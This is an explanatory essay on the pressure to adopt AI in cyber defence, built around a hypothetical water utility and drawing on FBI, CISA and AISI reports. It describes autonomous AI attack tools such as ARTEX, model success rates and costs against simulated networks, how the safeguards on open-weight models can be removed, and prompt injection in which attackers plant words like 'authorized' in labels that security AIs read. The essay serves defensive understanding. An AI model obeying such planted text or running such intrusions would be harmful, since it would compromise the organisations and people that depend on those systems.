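# Competitive pressure to adopt AI when organisations without it become security liabilities

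## What it means to abstain from AI in cyber defence

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, noticing the ones who get in, and repairing whatever let them in. Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work, and attackers use it too. A hypothetical regional water utility wants to do without it. The utility supplies about 40,000 people, runs a treatment plant and thirty pumping stations, and employs two people to look after its computers, phones and printers. A security firm offers it software built on AI models, but the board declines. It does not want to put a system near the pumps if nobody on the staff understands it, and it does not want its network data on another company's servers.

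Those are respectable reasons, but the utility's computers connect to other people's, and its attackers have not made the same decision. If refusing AI makes the utility easier to break into, some of the harm falls on its customers, the firms that connect to it and its insurer, giving them all a reason to press the board to adopt AI. Can an organisation like this keep refusing and stay safe? If it can't, in what sense is adopting AI still its choice?

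An Abstainer is an organisation that does not use AI in its own cyber defence, either because it prefers not to or because it cannot get or afford it.

Attackers targeted real utilities of about this kind in July 2026. They went after more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota in the last week of the month, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said attackers targeted over 100 water systems that month. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* lists the effects as changed passwords, reassigned network addresses, boil-water notices, and plants that staff had to run by hand. In August, federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against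 the same general type of equipment, according to Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. That warning does not establish that attackers used AI in the July intrusions. The disruption also stayed limited, according to Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*.

### How an intrusion runs

An intruder first looks for targets, often with scanning services that list the devices reachable from the public internet. The attackers in the August warning used such services to find programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The intruder then needs a way in, usually an unpatched software flaw or a compromised password. One common method is password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts.

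That gets the intruder one machine, often an unimportant one. The intruder then collects whatever credentials the machine holds and uses them to reach a better machine, then a better one again, which defenders call lateral movement. In the authorised test behind CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the agency's staff moved this way into administrators' workstations and other parts of the network, and reached the office computers of people who administer and operate critical infrastructure. Throughout an attack, an intruder has to stay connected to the machines it controls and avoid notice. At the end it copies data out, encrypts files and demands a ransom, or, at a water utility, changes what a pump does.

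An attacker might enter the imagined utility through a contractor's remote-access account, move to an office computer, find a saved password there, and use it to reach the engineer's laptop and then the pumps. The path might be much shorter if the utility's controllers face the internet. Brian Proctor, who runs a firm that tests industrial systems, told Greig that most owners of these controllers don't know that theirs do, because an outside vendor set them up that way.

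Traditionally, only the most technically sophisticated attackers could work across every stage of an attack, according to a 2026 study of attackers who use AI by the AI company Anthropic. The FBI's public notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) describes attacks in which AI handles several stages, from the first scan to data theft, and rapidly chains together minor misconfigurations until it has administrative control.

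### Four jobs for AI on the defending side

AI defence means using AI models to find flaws, fix them, detect intrusions, or respond to intrusions.

The first step is finding flaws. A model reads program code or system settings, or probes the network as an attacker would, and lists the openings. Organisations have long hired people to do this once or twice a year. The FBI now recommends automated testing as well, arguing that a periodic test measures resistance only to attackers who work at human speed.

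Defenders sort alerts once something has happened. Monitoring software produces far more warnings than two people can read, and most of them are harmless. A model can group them, rank them, and explain why the top one deserves attention. Older tools compare activity with lists of known bad files and addresses, so they miss attacks that aren't on the lists. When CISA (2024) broke into a federal civilian agency as a test, the agency's reliance on "known-bad" detection made the team's other methods harder to spot. The agency had also collected and kept its logs badly, so a model would have had little to work with.

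Containment means cutting an intruder off, by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen password. Darktrace, a security vendor, says in *Better the Devil You Know* that one of its own products acts by itself against activity that is unusual for a network. At a water utility, containment can also do damage, since wrongly disconnecting a controller causes an outage. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace told Sabin that many critical infrastructure operators have systems they cannot simply switch off.

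The last job is writing repairs, and the utility has little part in it. It did not write the software in its controllers and cannot rewrite it, but the manufacturer can. If the manufacturer uses AI to produce the repair, every customer who installs it benefits, including Abstainers. A repair that the software's maker or maintainer produces for everyone is called an upstream fix. An organisation that refuses AI in its own defence can therefore still benefit considerably from other people's use of it, provided it installs the updates. At the utility, that work falls to two overworked technicians.

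### Ordinary automation, AI and "Super Intelligence"

A lot of security software acts automatically without being AI. "Lock the account after ten failed logins" is a fixed rule. A person chose the condition and the response, anyone can read the rule, and the same input always produces the same result. An AI model derives its behaviour from data. It can flag a login that breaks no written rule, and its makers may be unable to explain exactly why.

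US law draws roughly the same line. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That part might cover a fairly simple program, but the definition also requires the system to perceive an environment and "abstract such perceptions into models" through automated analysis. A spam filter that learned from millions of messages does this, while a ten-failures rule does not. Few organisations with modern email therefore use no AI at all, and boards in 2026 are really deciding whether to adopt newer tools that read code and logs and may act on what they find.

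The FBI's December notice recommends that basic containment, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, should run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. An Abstainer can follow this advice without AI by using fixed rules, at least for the patterns that the rules' writers foresaw.

The notice also uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that under the order it has the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI-enabled attack" is therefore an attack that uses AI of any sort. Statutes, contracts and earlier documents keep their old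 wording, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, though the order also starts work on a new statutory definition. Both terms remain in use. The June 2026 order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the old term in its title, some agencies use both terms on one page, and California has told its agencies to keep saying AI.

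### Degrees of abstention

Refusal need not be total. There are four positions an organisation can take:

1. No AI at all. People and fixed rules do everything.
2. Only models that run on the organisation's own machines.
3. AI that advises but cannot act. A model may rank alerts or propose a repair, and a person decides.
4. Full use, in which AI also acts, for instance by disconnecting a machine at three in the morning.

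Only the first is abstention in the strict sense. The middle two are partial refusals. Running models locally addresses the board's objection about data, and it usually means using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. No supplier can then read the utility's logs or withdraw the service. The utility does need suitable hardware and someone who can maintain the system, and it has two technicians. Keeping AI in an advisory role addresses the objection about pumps. An organisation can do both by using a local model that only advises.

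Defence is slower when AI only advises, since at night there may be nobody to act on the advice. The case for this arrangement rests on how AI agents fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models that act leave people fewer chances to step in before harm occurs. An outsider can also hijack a model by planting instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Security tools are especially exposed to this because their job is to read material from attackers. The FBI warns, for example, that attackers may put reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan" into the label that a program sends to identify itself. Such labels end up in the logs that an AI reads when it sorts alerts.

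The FBI advises that a system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to change system settings, alter records or make payments unless a person validates the step. This is in some tension with the advice to automate containment, because isolating a machine looks a lot like changing a system setting. One way to satisfy both is to use fixed rules for fast containment and let AI advise on the rest. For the water utility, that would be a partial refusal of AI that the FBI's recommendations more or less support.

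### Choosing to abstain and having to

Many small utilities never make the kind of decision the imagined board made. Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?* addresses utilities that have no dedicated security staff, and its *From Compliance To Resilience* recounts CISA's repeated warnings that water systems often lack the money and technical capacity for rigorous security of any kind. AI is a low priority for these utilities. Large organisations are generally further along with AI defence than small ones, and most of the small ones did not reach their position through debate.

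Forced and chosen abstention look the same to an attacker, but they call for different remedies. Money, shared services or simpler tools may end forced abstention. The US government has taken a small step in that direction with the June 2026 order, which directs agencies to expand access to AI-enabled security tools, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, in CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), want hands-on help for smaller water systems and stronger defences for large ones. These measures don't help a board that has the money but objects to the technology, because it needs a way to be safe without AI.

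In practice, it is often unclear why an organisation abstains. A board may give principled reasons for refusing AI tools that it could not have afforded anyway. Offering a subsidy would show whether the board refused because of principle or cost.

### Three ways to be a liability

A security liability is an organisation whose weakness raises its own or others' expected losses. An Abstainer may be a liability in three senses, which are easy to confuse.

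A utility that refuses AI defence may be a liability to itself. Suppose it faces a 5% chance each year of an intrusion that would cost it $4 million, and that AI defence would cut the chance to 3%. Its expected loss would fall from $200,000 a year to $120,000, so refusing costs it $80,000 a year on average. Refusing is still cheaper if the software and the person to run it cost $120,000 a year. The comparison should also include losses that AI defence itself would cause, such as wrong disconnections and hijacked tools.

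A utility that abstains from AI in cyber defence may be a liability to its partners. This is a case of interdependent security, in which a breach at one organisation can spread to others, so each one's safety depends on the rest. The utility and an engineering contractor with a login to its systems are each exposed to breaches at the other. The utility's choice may also affect organisations with no connection to it through attack displacement, the shift of attacks from better protected targets to worse protected ones. In that case the weak utility draws attackers away from its neighbours, making them safer.

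Insurers and courts may also see the utility as a liability. An insurer can charge it more or decline to cover it. After a breach, a court can ask whether it took reasonable care and hold it legally liable if it did not. Legal liability does not always match actual weakness. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups sued, as Sabin recounts. Utilities that skip those measures are no safer since the withdrawal, but they no longer break that rule. Conversely, if most utilities buy AI defence, a well-run Abstainer may look careless in court merely because it is unusual.

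### Externalities and equilibria

Two ideas from economics connect these senses to the pressure on the board. The first is the externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others who have no say in it. When a breach at the utility spreads to its contractor, the contractor's loss is an externality of the utility's weak defences, and the utility's sum above does not include it. Adopting AI can also create an externality if it merely diverts attackers to a neighbouring organisation, which then suffers the losses.

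Suppose a gang attacks one of two neighbouring utilities each year. An attack costs the victim 10, and AI defence costs 2. AI defence diverts attacks without weakening them, so if only one utility has it, the gang attacks the other. If both or neither have it, the gang chooses at random. If neither adopts, each expects to lose 5. If one adopts, it pays 2 and its neighbour loses 10. If both adopt, each pays 2 and still expects to lose 5, for a total of 7. Adopting is therefore cheaper whatever the neighbour does, at 2 against 5 if the neighbour abstains and 7 against 10 if it adopts. Both adopting is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither utility can do better by changing only its own choice, yet it leaves both worse off than if neither had adopted.

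The outcome changes if AI defence also halves the damage when the gang attacks a protected utility. If both utilities adopt it, each pays 2 and expects to lose 2.5, and the total of 4.5 is less than the 5 that each expected to lose at the start. The two boards are under just as much pressure to adopt as before, but now both gain by doing so.

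## How AI changes the cost and speed of attacks

The gang in that example attacks only one utility a year, which used to be a fair picture of serious intrusions. Each intrusion took a skilled person days, so attackers chose victims valuable enough to justify the time. AI makes an attempt cheap, so attackers may now find it worth spending an evening of computing time on organisations that never justified a week of a skilled intruder's work.

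### A network with 32 steps

The best public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which suppliers bill for.

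No AI model completed AISI's simulated network attack until April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control equipment and so more relevant to a water utility, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, the older version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

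AISI put no defenders or defensive software into these networks, and it did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks that an intruder has already entered. The imagined utility might well have such a network.

Published prices for an attempt differ widely. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the technology writer Drew Breunig put ten Mythos attempts at $125,000, or $12,500 each. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave about $85 for a run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos costs more than Opus, but most of the gap probably comes from how Breunig counted. An agent spends most of its tokens rereading its own earlier work, which suppliers bill at a small fraction of the price of new text, and Breunig appears to have priced every token as new text.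 Even if Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus, an attempt would cost about $425.

An attacker's average cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. That is about $41,700 at Breunig's price and April's success rate, and about $700 at $425 an attempt and the newer version's success rate. A human expert charging $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for the same 20 hours.

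Suppose a gang demands $100,000 per break-in and one victim in five pays, so breaking into the utility is worth $20,000 on average. The gang leaves the utility alone if each successful break-in costs $41,700, but at $700 it attacks the utility and every similar one it can reach, even though the utility's defences are the same. These figures leave out the gang's servers, money laundering and risk of arrest, so the real break-even point is higher, but cheaper tokens still lower it.

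### Harder networks and downloadable models

AISI's next networks were better protected. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has security software on each machine, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators, and AISI did not plant a route for attackers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The median time and cost were 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took about five hours (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

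AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. The test therefore doesn't show how the models would fare against active defenders, but it does weaken the case for leaving a carefully configured network unattended.

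Most attackers cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, because the public version has them on. They can use open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, a gap that had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheap to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 on average, and DeepSeek did worse.

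Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the strongest closed models. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but it finished the whole network once in ten attempts.

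A one-in-ten success rate is tolerable for an automated attack because a program can keep trying. If a Kimi K3 run cost the same $46 as a GLM-5.2 run, each success would cost $460 on average. An attacker who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success, provided the target didn't notice the failures. A real target might notice them.

By December open-weight models had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. The lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed about the same as both have improved, so an attacker can now download a model roughly as capable as the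 best closed models of five months earlier.

### Does the bigger spender win?

In the April results, none of the models showed diminishing returns up to 100 million tokens, so Breunig reasoned that a model might keep finding ways in for as long as somebody paid. If so, he concluded, a defender has to spend more tokens discovering flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared this with proof of work, in which cryptocurrency computers race to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error, and the owner of the most computing power wins most often.

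Under Breunig's rule, cheaper tokens do not help the defender, because if the price falls tenfold, both sides buy ten times as many. The defender's cost depends on what the break-in is worth to the attacker. If a gang will spend up to $20,000 on attacking the utility, the utility must spend more than that on attacking its own systems, which is about 120 runs at $168 each. An Abstainer makes no such runs, so under the rule an attacker who tries hard enough will break in.

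The evidence for the rule is thin, though. AISI built The Last Ones as a fixed, finite chain of weaknesses, so a model's continued progress through it is weak evidence about whether flaws in a real program or network ever run out.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied on his blog that the analogy fails at this point. Anyone who keeps guessing at a cryptocurrency puzzle will eventually solve it, but a program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths, and after enough runs a model has explored the ones it can make sense of. More runs then add little, and the model's capability becomes the limit. His example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that appears only when several separate mistakes combine. A weaker model could read that code any number of times without connecting them. On this view, the side with the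 better model wins, especially if it gets that model first.

Later tests mostly favour Sanfilippo. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time and its successors succeeded every time, which looks much more like a threshold of ability than a difference in spending. In the joint British and American assessment, the leading US models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks built on real browser flaws, and Kimi K3 in none. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, while neither solved any in the top tier. Breunig is still partly right, because a larger budget does turn up more of the flaws that a model is able to find.

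His rule also leaves out the defender's ability to repair flaws. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws that a model can find, and each run has a 30% chance of finding any given one. The maker runs the model 20 times and repairs whatever it finds. Each flaw has a 0.7^20 chance of surviving all 20 runs, about 0.08%, so on average 0.016 flaws remain. An attacker who then runs the same model 10,000 times will almost always find nothing, despite spending 500 times as much, because the maker needs to repair each flaw only once.

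The maker of closed software also has the advantage of holding the source code, while attackers must work from the finished program. Both sides can read open-source code, but its users can share the cost of searching it for vulnerabilities, as Willison (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. If 10,000 organisations depend on a library and each pays $10, the maintainers have $100,000 to spend on the search. Breunig adds that attackers will also spend more on a popular library because it is a more valuable target.

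Finding and fixing flaws does not keep software safe for long. Programmers add new code, which has new flaws, and a better model can find flaws that the old one could not, so software makers have to search again with each generation of models. Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, makers with access to the closed ones have some months to do this before everyone else has the same ability.

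The utility is in a weaker position than a software maker because it cannot rewrite its controllers' software. But it has the map of its own network and the passwords to it, which an attacker has to discover, and it could use them to look for its own mistakes. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes doing this on its own cloud platform over two weeks. An Abstainer gives up that advantage unless its technicians do the search by hand. Networks also change, and every new contractor account or forgotten laptop can reopen a route that somebody closed last year, so a repair is more likely to last in a program than in the organisation that runs it.

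### ARTEX

Attackers were already using AI before GPT-6.2 Astra. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family, were the most common in the attackers' copies it examined.

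The FBI published its first notice on ARTEX on 13 November, and JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints much of it. Attackers had used the tool since at least August against ten sectors, including finance, government, energy, healthcare and law. Some intrusions took under three hours from first targeting to administrator-level access. In South Korea, financially motivated attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also described an attack on customers of one backup service that led to attempted logins at many other organisations.

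The developer took the code down on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it, and somebody was selling a commercial version. The Hacker News counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet between 1 June and 24 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. The FBI's figure of over 1,600 in early November is lower partly because it covers a single moment rather than almost six months.

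Some of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers, and many of them may have started using ARTEX because of news coverage around the takedown. Still, removing the code did not stop its spread, so defenders can't expect much from takedowns of a tool that anyone may copy.

The FBI's second notice, of 5 December, extended the warning from ARTEX to all such tools and added law enforcement to the list of targets (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). A few days earlier, CISA said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It also stressed that these tools use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before. The tools make attacks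 faster and let attackers target more organisations by more routes.

It is hard to tell how much damage this has done. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents in December. CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The security firm CrowdStrike linked one October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group using ARTEX. Officials have not connected ARTEX with the outages at Microsoft, US airports and several banks that coincided with the first notice (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

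People still choose the targets, set the objective and supervise the runs, while the agents do the slow work in between. The FBI therefore expects small groups to run several intrusions at once on a scale they could not manage before, and people with little technical skill to attempt complex ones. Attacking a town's water utility takes less of a person's time, so the utility faces much the same increase in risk as if attackers had become more interested in it in July 2026.

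### Why speed takes the decision away from people

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The FBI likewise describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, but warns that the attack may reach its goal before defenders can coordinate. The weak point in the defence is then the time between the alert and the response.

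A three-hour intrusion at the utility might begin at 2:00 on a Saturday morning. By 2:20 the intruder's agents are inside through a contractor's account, and at 2:25 the monitoring software raises an alert. The alerting service phones the technician on call at 2:40, and by 3:10 she is awake and logged in. She needs 40 minutes to work out that this is probably not the contractor working late. Cutting off remote access will also stop the contractor from seeing the pumps, so she wants the manager's permission, but the manager doesn't pick up the phone until 4:20. She closes the connection at 4:35, 25 minutes before the intruder would have gained administrator control and been able to switch off the monitoring and lock her out.

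She beats the intruder by 25 minutes, but only because everything went right. The table shows the outcomes of faster intrusions, assuming the alert always comes 25 minutes after the start. "AI advice" means a model does the 40 minutes of sorting for her, and "prior permission" means she doesn't have to call the manager.

| Arrangement | Minutes from alert to cut-off | Three-hour intrusion (155 minutes left) | Two-hour intrusion (95 left) | One-hour intrusion (35 left) |
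|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician alone | 130 | stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| With prior permission | 100 | stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| With AI advice | 90 | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| With both | 60 | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Software acts by itself | 1 | stopped | stopped | stopped |

AI advice helps a technician decide faster, but the technician still has to wake up and log in. Once an intrusion takes less time than that, better advice no longer helps, and the only improvement left is to let software act without human approval. A board that adopted AI as an adviser, with a person in charge of every decision, will then come under pressure from the speed of attacks to give up that human control, even if the AI has performed perfectly.

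CISA and the FBI differ on how much of containment to automate. CISA wants designated people to take containment actions that the organisation has approved and tested beforehand (the second row of the table), while the FBI advises automating basic containment (the last row). CISA's approach keeps a person in the decision and works against the three-hour intrusion, but only the FBI's works against a faster one.

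The speed of attacks pushes the utility to respond automatically, which it could do with a fixed rule. A rule that suspends any contractor account that logs in at night and then tries to reach machines it has never used would have closed the connection at 2:26. But AI agents quickly alter requests that fail and immediately use any credentials they find, which makes their patterns harder to predict. The more those patterns vary, the stronger the case for using a model to decide which accounts to suspend.

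False alarms also cost money. With the earlier figures of a 5% chance each year of an intrusion costing $4 million, automatic containment that stopped one intrusion in four would save an average of $50,000 a year. If each false alarm costs $1,000 in overtime while staff run a pumping station by hand, those savings would cover about 50 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week. That rate would be acceptable for suspending office accounts but far too high for disconnecting pumps, because one misfire during a fire or a burst main could outweigh years of savings. An attacker who understands the system might also trigger it on purpose. The utility would do better to automate the cut-off for accounts and remote logins and leave the pumps to people.

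The organisation can also try to slow the intruder down. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for Zero Energy, which AISI had configured carefully. At that pace, an intrusion that starts at six in the evening ends after nine the next morning, when both technicians are at their desks. At the pace of the fastest run, which took about five hours, it would end at about eleven at night. Even then, the technician on call would have hours to respond if something in the network had raised an alert.

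## How much protection AI defence adds, and what works without it

The utility examples so far have used invented figures for how well AI defence works. In one, it cut the yearly chance of an intrusion from 5% to 3%, and in another it stopped one intrusion in four. Measuring the real effect would require giving AI defence to a few hundred organisations chosen at random, withholding it from a few hundred others, and counting break-ins for years. Researchers have mostly measured easier things, such as how analysts perform on exercises and what breaches cost.

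### Trials, surveys and claims

The cleanest results come from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2023) randomly gave some outside participants the assistant while they worked in a test system. The participants summarised an incident, analysed a suspicious script, wrote a report and decided how to respond. Novices with the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. Experienced analysts gained less, with 7% higher accuracy and 22% higher speed.

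The trial assigned the assistant at random, so better analysts could not have chosen it for themselves. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial involved no real attacks. In the Saturday-night intrusion, the technician spent 40 minutes working out what the alert meant, so a 26% saving would have cut only about ten minutes from the 130 between alert and cut-off. The models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023 and would probably save more time.

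In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono, Grana and Xu studied live work rather than exercises. Organisations that adopted Microsoft's assistant resolved security incidents about 30% faster. But these organisations had chosen to adopt it, and the paper acknowledges that unobserved differences between them and non-adopters prevent a firm causal conclusion.

Vendors often quote IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had breaches that cost $1.9 million less on average, and contained them 80 days sooner, than those that used neither. IBM paid for the study and sells security products. The study also groups AI with ordinary automation, which makes it nearly useless to a board that accepts automation but refuses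 AI. Because it includes only organisations that had a breach, it cannot show whether AI makes breaches rarer.

Adopters may have fewer breaches because they are better run. Suppose half of 1,000 organisations are well run, with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, and half are badly run, with an 8% chance. If AI defence does nothing, but 80% of the well-run organisations buy it and only 20% of the others do, the 500 adopters would expect 16 breaches a year and the 500 abstainers 34. Abstainers would be more than twice as likely to suffer a breach, entirely because of differences in management.

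Insurance data at least covers firms that had no breach. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Customers that applied secure baseline settings to their servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those that repaired serious flaws within seven days were half as likely to have one, but only 24% of customers did so. Those that required a second proof of identity at every important login were 1.4 times less likely to have one. The insurer Coalition scans its policyholders' networks itself, so it doesn't depend on their answers. Its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that businesses with Microsoft's remote desktop service exposed to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim.

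The management problem affects these figures too, since a firm that patches within a week probably does many other things well. Marsh and Coalition also sell security services. Neither study measured the effect of AI, but both show that large differences in risk are associated with habits that an Abstainer can adopt immediately.

Some evidence comes from attackers, who have no product to sell. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, blocked intruders who tried several ways of reaching the machines that control a Windows network. Intruders also listed the machines that lacked one such product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, evidently because they thought those machines were worth finding.

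Products of this kind mix fixed rules with machine learning, and the FBI doesn't identify which part did the blocking. If the water utility's board refuses everything that contains a learned model, it may give up a protection backed by some of the best evidence from real attacks. It would lose less by refusing only tools that read logs and act on their own conclusions.

### The FBI's advice, sorted

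In CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter*, Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, argues that defence against AI-assisted attacks hasn't changed. The entry methods the FBI recorded for ARTEX support this. They include weak administrator passwords, passwords left in web page code, stolen remote-access settings, and services that required no login. None of the actions in CISA's alert on these tools requires AI either. CISA recommends exposing fewer systems, updating promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, giving accounts minimal permissions, dividing networks into sections, storing logs where an intruder can't alter them, and rehearsing plans.

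The table sorts the main recommendations in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Three of them, on request limits, identity logs and exposed secrets, come from Ferris's summary in *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* (2026).

| Recommendation | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet and list the ones that stay | Staff time |
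| Restrict administrative pages to trusted networks | Staff time |
| First repair the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems | Knowledge of one's own network |
| Replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived, narrow ones | A change of set-up |
| Require human approval before a tool that reads outside material pays money or changes records or settings | A procedure |
| Revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines at once | Ordinary automation |
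| Limit how fast outside programs can send requests | Ordinary automation |
| Watch identity logs for new credentials and new administrators | Ordinary automation |
| Scan continuously for exposed passwords and keys | Ordinary automation |
| Test the network automatically for routes to administrator control | Ordinary automation for known routes, AI for unusual ones |

AI has a clear advantage only in the last row. Conventional tools can follow known kinds of route, but the FBI is concerned about attackers who combine several trivial mistakes in a way that nobody has written down. An AI tester can look for such combinations, and it works quickly. Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own*, describes an agent from the company PortSwigger that sent 15,312 requests to an online shop in 59 seconds and found five serious flaws without logging in. PortSwigger had built the shop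 to be vulnerable, so the demonstration is better evidence of speed than of success against real targets. Hinton also cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploited software flaw. That was the most common way in, but testing for flaws does not address most of the other 68%.

Human approval is an odd entry in the list because it protects organisations from their own AI tools, and organisations without such tools don't need it.

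An Abstainer can therefore follow nearly all of the advice. The FBI gives no measurements of how much each step helps, so it is unclear whether that is enough. AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that such steps have limits, since the best models took over even that carefully configured network every time when nobody was watching it.

It seems sensible for the utility to start by finding and disconnecting its internet-facing pump controllers. Two technicians can probably do this in less time than they would need to choose an AI supplier. The next step is to give the contractor short-lived credentials. If the contractor's login had expired on Friday evening, the Saturday intruder would have needed another way in.

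### Two flaws in PHP

Much of the utility's safety depends on code that other people write, as many organisations learned on the same day in October 2026. About 70% of the websites whose server language is known use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). If the utility has a page where customers pay their bills, there is a good chance that PHP produces it.

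PHP had two critical flaws that could let an attacker without an account run code on the server. One involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request may use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that hit the limit at the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-prepared data behind. PHP could later treat that data as valid and corrupt its own memory. An attacker who controls the corruption can use it to take control of the program.

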